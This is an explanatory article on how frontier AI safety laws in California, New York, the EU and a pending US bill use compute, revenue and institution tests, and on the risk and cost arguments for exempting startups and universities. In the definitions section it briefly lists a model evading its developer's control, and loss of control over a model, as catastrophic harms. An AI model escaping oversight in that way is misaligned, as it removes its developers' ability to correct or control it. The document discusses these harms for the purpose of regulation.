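# Exemptions for startups and academic labs in frontier AI safety rules

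## How frontier safety rules decide which developers they cover

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that place special duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California adopted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York followed in December. The European Union and South Korea also have rules, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. The American laws concern very large-scale harm, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, and leave subjects like privacy and discrimination to other legislation.

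Most frontier safety rules exempt some developers or reduce their obligations, which mainly benefits startups, other small firms and universities. Supporters of the exemptions argue that small developers' models are less dangerous and that compliance would cost these developers too much. Under both California's law and the main federal bill, a developer's duties depend on numerical thresholds, and neither defines "startup".

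### What covered developers must do

The duties vary little from one American law to the next. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes the shared core of the California and New York laws as published risk frameworks and reports of safety incidents to state officials. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, finds much the same package in Illinois's SB 315, along with reports on individual models and protection for whistleblowers, in FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The usual duties are these:

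- A published safety framework sets out how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe from its models.
- A model report, which the laws call a transparency report, accompanies each new model and describes its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions.
- Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong, such as a loss of control over a model.
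- An outside audit brings in an independent party to check whether the developer has followed its own framework.

Not every covered developer has all four duties. The clearest example is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to publish model reports and report serious incidents. "Large" frontier developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. "Very large" ones would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, since the yearly audit checks only whether they kept to them. Under California's law, all frontier developers must publish model reports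 and report incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework. An "exemption" for a small developer therefore often removes only some of its duties.

The harm behind these duties has a precise legal meaning. California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

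- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

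The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes some of the terms. Its weapons clause covers any assistance "that is not publicly available", whether or not it reaches expert level, and extends to cyber weapons. The bill does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also broadens what counts as a reportable incident. California treats theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model) as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition the bill drops.

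Neither definition of catastrophic risk depends on the developer's size, so fifty deaths count the same whoever trained the model. Size only affects whether a developer has duties under the law in the first place.

### The three tests of coverage

A rule can leave a developer out because of its model, its size or the kind of institution it is.

The model test is usually based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer applies. The law covers a developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed that threshold, even if it hasn't finished the model. SB 53 imposes no frontier duties on developers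 whose models stay below the threshold, regardless of their wealth.

Another bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sets its model threshold at more than $100 million in training compute, priced at US cloud rates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The amount of computing needed to reach that threshold changes with prices, unlike a threshold set as a number of operations.

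The size test is based on revenue. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations and combined revenues of $499 million is still a frontier developer, but the heavier duties don't apply to it.

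The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by their revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenues and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because both conditions must hold, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on development but taken in only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier.

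The July bill would still cover low-revenue frontier developers, because it sets no revenue threshold for that basic category. An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, did set one, as FPF noted at the time, and could have excluded them from the category altogether. The July bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of the frontier developer. The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its size test at $500 million in prior-year revenue from the particular system, so it would not cover a wealthy company with a powerful system that it has not yet sold.

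The institution test is based on what kind of organization the developer is or what it is training the model for. New York excludes accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and the EU's AI Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such exclusion, so a university that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would in principle count as a frontier developer.

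### Measuring training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. For language models there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters in the model (roughly, its weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

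Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and well under half of California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

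Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that used 32 billion at a time would need only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text as Llama, which is below even the European threshold. The formula leaves out part of the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. SB 53 counts that computation, so an estimate based only on the original training text can be too low. A developer can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run.

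### Inputs, abilities and facts about the firm

A compute threshold is based on how much compute a developer uses to train a model. Its practical advantage is that the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A capability threshold is based on what a model can be shown to do, such as give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so no one can apply it until there is a model to test. An entity-based trigger uses facts about the firm, such as revenue or research spending, which an accountant can establish without knowing anything about the model.

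Legislators who worry about catastrophe care about capability, but the law uses compute and revenue as proxies because they are easier to measure. Like any proxy, they can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. A developer might use 10^26 operations on a mediocre model and take on duties that its risk does not justify, while another might reach a dangerous ability with far less compute or money and have no duties.

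In the American rules, capability thresholds apply only to developers that are already covered. The U.S. House of Representatives text uses compute, revenue and spending to define a large frontier developer. It would then require each of these developers to identify the risk thresholds it uses and to assess whether any of its models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer below the compute line would have no duty under the bill to run the tests that might show its model to be dangerous. The EU comes closer to using capability to decide coverage, since the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other criteria.

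The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act call their framework "risk-based", and the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also says that its requirements are tiered by developer size. These descriptions are consistent only if larger developers pose more risk. To allow for cases where they do not, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The review would have to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold.

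### The main regimes in December 2026

The table lists the tests in the six main regimes. For the American laws and the federal bill, the size test marks where the heavier duties begin.

| Regime | Model test | Size test | Institution test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | None for coverage | Leaves out models developed solely for scientific research | Duties for general-purpose models in application since August 2025 |
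| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | None in its definitions | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Leaves out accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Unconfirmed | Passed by the legislature; signature unconfirmed |
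| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria set by decree | None for the safety duties | None specific to universities | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | None in its definitions | Pending in the House; under revision |

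The American state laws became similar only recently. New York's first version differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on the condition that it be amended, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, the main association for privacy professionals, says the amendment brought New York into line with California. FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* likewise found the scope of the two laws largely identical. Bills in other states, including Michigan, follow a similar approach, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

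The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's, and it has no revenue test. A small firm with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would therefore face the EU's systemic-risk rules but none of the two states' frontier duties.

The status of Illinois's SB 315 is less clear. In June 2026, FPF listed it as awaiting the governor's signature, while the Office of Rep. Trahan already counts it among the state frontier-safety statutes the federal bill targets.

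No binding federal law on frontier AI exists. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of that month, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's account of 26 November describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act but mentions no hearing or vote on it. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on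 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so the federal thresholds would determine which developers have those duties nationwide. Trahan's outline of a rewrite, released on 19 November, would instead let more protective state laws stand, although the full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) came out ten days later. Under that version, a state could presumably set a lower revenue threshold than Congress, or none at all, and cover small developers that the federal law had placed in its lightest tier.

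## The argument from risk: why less capable models are exempted

The argument from risk has four steps:

1. Frontier safety duties exist to prevent catastrophic harm.
2. A model can contribute to such harm only if it has abilities that less capable models lack.
3. Models below that level of ability add little to the danger people already face.
4. Duties on the developers of those models therefore impose costs and protect nobody.

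If the first three statements are true, the conclusion is hard to reject. But it applies only to models below a danger level, regardless of the developer's revenue. Anyone who uses this argument to exempt small firms must also believe that those firms do not have dangerous models.

### What the duties are for

The main purpose of the American laws is plainly to prevent catastrophic harm, but another is to find out how large the risk is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes reducing that uncertainty as arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a year before California adopted SB 53, takes a similar view. It notes that experts disagree about how probable severe harm is, and it recommends policies that generate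 evidence.

Exempting less capable models deprives regulators of some test results, which are useful even when they show no dangerous abilities. The loss is modest if new abilities usually appear first in the largest companies' models, because regulators can learn the most from testing those.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Whether dangerous help requires a highly capable model is partly an empirical question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human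 cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants had no protocol, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

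Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

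Fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, which left the trial too small. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, about nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, and better evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months.

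Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice, which helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models or more practised users could reduce some of these obstacles, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it did not study trained biologists.

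The age of the models in the trial matters less for exemptions, because a developer a year or more behind the leaders would have models of roughly the same ability in late 2026. The result gives some support to the view that such models give little extra help to untrained users working alone. It cannot show the level of ability at which models become dangerous, and it has little bearing on what the leading models of 2026 can do.

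### The levels that developers declare

While the trial was running, OpenAI made a more cautious judgment about models of the same generation. On 17 July it published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) to accompany ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which links safeguards to levels of ability. It had never done so before, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The High level means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and described the decision as precautionary.

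Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards prompted by the decision included refusing prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI then made the same decision, with the same caveat, about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Participants in the trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the work ended.

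Hong and colleagues looked for a measurable benefit to novices and could not establish one for the core sequence, whereas OpenAI added safeguards because it could not be confident that the benefit was small. These positions are compatible, since a trial can fail to detect a danger that a developer also cannot rule out, but they place the burden of proof differently. A legislature also has to choose where to place it. If it waits for proof of danger, it can exempt a great many models. Under OpenAI's standard, a small firm with a model as capable as gpt-5-thinking would need safeguards too, at least until there was better evidence.

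### Marginal risk and its baseline

The claim that weaker models add little danger depends on what one compares them with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a method for making this comparison. They were writing about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but the central idea applies to any model:

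marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

An analyst can measure the risk a model adds against a baseline, such as a world with web search and no AI, or one in which people can already use other companies' models. The analyst names a threat and who might carry it out, describes the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence that the model makes things worse. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded only that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the feared dangers were unreal.

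The paper reached different conclusions about its two examples. In early 2024, it judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. It judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images are not catastrophic in the sense of the frontier laws, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model weak in one area is harmless in all of them.

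SB 53's exclusion of information available elsewhere is a simple marginal-risk test. This is sensible because a model that repeats what a library book explains gives no one a new ability to cause harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open models that merely replicate cheap and accessible capabilities, but adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

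Comparing a model only with more capable models can make its added risk look too small. Suppose a leading company's model could help with a biological weapon, but the company monitors its users and blocks most dangerous requests. A small developer then releases a slightly less capable model without such safeguards. The new model adds no new ability, but it may greatly help someone whom the leading company would have blocked. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that anyone comparing an open release with a restricted one must examine how well the restrictions work. The unguarded model adds less risk if they work poorly, so an exempt model of the same ability can add more risk as frontier rules make large companies' safeguards more effective.

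Another problem is that the baseline for measuring added risk can change. Developers can compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes their policies as inconsistent about which they use. With the more recent baseline, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. If ten successive models each raised the yearly chance of some disaster by 10% of the level left by the previous one, each would pass a test that allows a 10% increase, but together they would multiply the original chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

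*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares marginal risk in AI with a rule in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The comparison works best when the existing level of safety is acceptable and stable. In AI, the state of the art may have become more dangerous since developers last compared their models with it, which researchers often call the "boiling frog" problem.

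Competition makes the drift worse. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Its paper *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the use of marginal risk sensible in general, but a company with such a clause can match the least careful developer in the market. If that developer is exempt, its choices can lower the standard for companies that the law does cover. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from 2024, similarly warns that if companies count models that competitors are only expected to release, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

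One remedy is to set a limit on total risk and check marginal increases against it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends. Better defences can also keep marginal risk low as models improve. Open-weight releases need particular care, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release only by how much risk it adds compared with the developer's previous release.

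### Behind the frontier or below the danger level

A model can be "less capable" in a relative sense, because it trails the best current models, or in an absolute sense, because it lacks the abilities needed to cause catastrophic harm. The argument from risk requires the absolute sense. A model two years behind the leading models can still be dangerous if they gained those abilities three years ago.

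A model can fall behind the frontier without losing any of its abilities, as gpt-5-thinking shows. In August 2025 it was among the most capable models available, and OpenAI treated it as needing safeguards against biological misuse. As of December 2026, newer models have overtaken it. If a startup released an equally capable model now, that model would be behind the frontier but could still explain as much to a novice as the one that led OpenAI to act. Trailing newer models is not a good reason to treat the startup's model more lightly. Society's defences may have changed since August 2025, or evidence may have emerged that OpenAI was too cautious, and either would be a good reason.

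OpenAI did not apply its High level in biology to any model it launched before July 2025, including models that were the best available when they came out. Some of those may have been at the frontier but below the danger level. A rule that covers only frontier models can therefore burden the developer of a harmless model in one year and fail to cover a dangerous but less advanced model in another.

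Compute thresholds are fixed numbers, but they are set relative to the frontier models of the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's earlier, unsuccessful bill, was meant to catch the generation of models after GPT-4 and its contemporaries. They know of no finding that models above that threshold are particularly likely to have catastrophic potential. SB 53 uses the same figure, which may still be a reasonable proxy for danger, though it does not mark a measured level of it.

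### What duties on weaker models could achieve

Even if a model is harmless, someone has to establish that it is below the danger level, and its developer is usually best placed to do so before release. Requiring developers to run a short set of tests could therefore protect people even if most of the models passed. Exempting developers from all duties means assuming, without testing, that their models are below the danger level.

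The strength of this objection depends on the duty. A yearly outside audit of a small firm with a plainly weak model would probably accomplish little. A duty to report serious incidents requires almost no work until one occurs, and an incident casts doubt on the assumption that the model was harmless. The argument from risk therefore supports lighter duties for weaker models better than it supports a full exemption.

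Regulators have limited time and few technical experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a rule covering many firms would spread both too thinly. On this view, duties on harmless models waste money and also distract officials from dangerous ones, because officials who must read a thousand reports on unremarkable models may miss the one that matters. The argument assumes that officials would read every report with equal care, which they need not do, but it is still a real reason to keep the covered group small.

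### Rules on the frontier as a way to buy time

The strongest case for concentrating on the most capable models does not require followers to be safe forever. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that developers who spend the most on compute will usually reach a new capability first, and that others will reach it later as costs fall. They write the relationship as

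p = f(i)

where p is the model's performance, i is the money invested in training compute, and f describes how efficiently money becomes performance. Better chips and better algorithms improve f over time. The improvement has an access effect, because a developer needs less money to reach a given performance. It also has a performance effect, because the same money buys a better model. Small developers can therefore reach yesterday's frontier while large ones move on to a new one.

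Some of the figures that Pilz and colleagues collect give a sense of the pace. The amount of computing that a dollar buys on AI chips had doubled about every two years, and in image recognition better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. If both rates applied to a dangerous capability, the cost of reaching it would halve about 1.8 times a year. The time before a smaller developer could afford it would then be roughly

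T ≈ log₂(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ 1.8 years

At the rate of progress seen in image recognition, a capability that first required $100 million of compute, the reported upper estimate for GPT-4, would cost $10 million after a little under two years and $1 million after less than four. These figures are only illustrative, since image recognition may be a poor guide to language models.

Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread the critical period. Rules for large developers can make this period useful by having the companies test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare. Preparation might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling laboratory equipment, or using the most advanced models to repair software before weaker models can exploit its flaws. Unlike the argument from risk, this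 argument also connects models to firms. A small developer may be exempt for now because a larger one will probably encounter the danger first and give warning.

The simple model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains. In practice, large companies have increased their spending fastest and keep many improvements secret, which lengthens their lead. A developer can lose its lead at once if it publishes its model's parameters or a thief steals them. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised models that need little compute, as with certain biological design tools. Large developers would then not see these abilities first and could not warn others.

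### When the lead time runs out

The reason for exempting smaller developers no longer holds once they can reach a dangerous capability, unless society can by then withstand its misuse. Better algorithms might also let them reach it while staying below the compute threshold. At the rate of improvement observed in image recognition, a capability that first required 3 × 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^26 about fifteen months later, and a new developer could then reproduce it without any duties under SB 53.

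Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour rules aimed at the largest developers, write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate serious risks from systems behind the frontier. Lawmakers could write separate rules for the firms that had such systems if there were a manageable number of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They most confidently support a very large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, including by using frontier models for defence.

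Resilience is more promising against some threats than others. A company can use a strong model to find and repair a flaw in its software before an attacker with a weaker one exploits it. In biology, the attacker may have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Where defence is this difficult, they say, governments may have to restrict access to the capability before it spreads widely.

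Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the leading companies would remain necessary even then, because the newest systems would still pose distinctive risks. That is a good reason to keep large developers covered, but not to exempt the others. An exemption based on lead time needs a way to end when the lead ends. The FRONTIER Act's review would not provide one, because it could only result in higher thresholds.

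## The argument from cost: why small firms are exempted

A firm with thirty employees has to do much of the same work to comply with a safety rule as one with thirty thousand, such as reading the law, writing a framework and setting up a way to report incidents. These costs take up a larger share of a small firm's budget, whatever its models can do, so they can deter people from starting firms and help established ones keep their position. Supporters of exemptions add that a regulator with few experts should have them focus on the largest developers.

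California's legislature adopted part of this argument in the findings that open SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes a finding that the state needs to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But a small company can be at the frontier, and only its size affects what it can afford. The legislators seem to have recognized this problem, since they also found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

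### How a fixed cost weighs on a small firm

Suppose a firm pays F dollars a year to comply whatever its size, plus v dollars for every dollar of its revenue R. Then

cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If the rules cost each firm $2 million a year regardless of size, they take 0.4% of revenue from a firm with $500 million and 20% from a firm with $10 million. The larger firm would barely notice the cost, while the smaller one might have to employ several fewer engineers.

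Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this case on behalf of startups in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the question. They expect complex rules to divert startups' money from building products, which would leave a more concentrated market and fewer choices for consumers.

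Measuring the burden against revenue can exaggerate it, however. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A startup that has trained such a model has already found the money to do so. If it has $10 million in revenue but has raised $1 billion from investors, duties costing $2 million would equal 20% of its revenue but 0.2% of what it raised. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for firms that train small models, which compute thresholds already leave out, and weaker for startups that can afford to train a frontier model.

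### What economists say about size exemptions

Economists studied exemptions for small firms long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), William Brock and David Evans showed that lighter rules for small firms can make society better off when compliance or enforcement has a cost that is the same for firms of any size. Regulating one more small firm may then cost more than the harm it prevents. C. Steven Bradford, a law professor, made a similar argument in *Does Size Matter?* (2004) and also counted the costs of the exemption itself, since officials must define and check who qualifies, and firms may change their behaviour to qualify.

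This reasoning works well when harm grows with the size of the firm. A small factory usually emits less smoke than a large one, so exempting it gives up little protection. Catastrophic risk may not depend on a firm's size, because a firm of twenty people can publish a model that anyone in the world can download. The economic case for exempting small firms applies to frontier AI only if their models are less dangerous, which supporters of the exemption have to show through the argument from risk.

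The best-known evidence that firms change their behaviour to stay below a size threshold comes from France, where many labour laws took effect when a firm reached 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in numbers just above, a pattern that economists call bunching. Some firms had evidently chosen to stay below the threshold when they could have grown.

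Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss arose because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not fall enough to keep everyone employed. A size exemption can therefore harm the economy even when every firm obeys the law.

Bunching is probably a minor problem at California's $500 million threshold. Suppose crossing it adds $2 million a year in costs and a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Holding revenue at $500 million to avoid that cost would be more profitable only if the firm's revenue would otherwise have been less than about $510 million. A fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in weeks. The incentive would be stronger at a $10 million threshold, where the same cost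 would cancel the profit on the next $10 million of revenue, so a firm would have to double in size before growth increased its profit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about scarce regulatory staff applies most strongly to duties that require close expert review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses one demanding example, in which a developer must submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Limiting this duty to a few well-resourced developers would lower the cost of enforcement and probably make reviews faster and more thorough.

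### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018, is a test of how a costly technology rule affects competition. It covers firms of nearly every size and gives small ones only limited relief.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Much of that increase came from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.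 The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

A study of mobile apps found a larger effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the rate of new app releases fell by half after the law took effect.

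These results support the claim that a uniform rule can hurt small firms and discourage new products. They are a loose guide to frontier AI, because a frontier law covers only a handful of businesses, far fewer than the vast number covered by the GDPR. The study of websites also gives a reason to doubt that an exemption would always help. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have preferred to keep large ones because those seemed safer under the new law. Exempting small suppliers from paperwork would not have removed that preference. Similarly, a hospital or bank might decline to buy from an AI startup that the law excused from publishing a safety framework.

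### Estimates of what frontier rules cost

The most detailed estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which The Future Society published while pressing for stricter rules on general-purpose models. The analysis compares the cost of complying with Article 28b, a demanding draft from the European Parliament, with the total investment needed to build a model.

The estimate has three parts. A team of five would spend three months on internal testing, at San Francisco salaries, for about €362,500. Outside evaluation would cost about €101,000, and documentation and quality management another €360,000. Those are the figures for a model trained with 10^24 operations. The Future Society assumed that internal testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, that outside evaluation also becomes more expensive, and that documentation costs the same for every model.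 Adding up the parts gives these totals:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost less than doubles. Because of this fixed-cost effect, the compliance cost is about 19 times as large a share of the investment for the smallest model as for the largest. But even for the smallest model that share is just over 1%, so The Future Society concluded that the burden was negligible at every level.

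Compliance could take a larger share of a startup's investment than the table shows. The Future Society assumed €41 million in yearly staff costs for every model, a figure it derived from OpenAI's spending. For the smallest model, this is about two-thirds of the investment. If a startup spent €5 million on staff instead, its total investment would be about €24 million and compliance would take 3.4% of it. Renting chips instead of buying them would raise the share further. The Future Society also counted only the work added by the law, assuming that each developer already has people testing its models for dangerous behaviour. A startup without such a team would have to build one.

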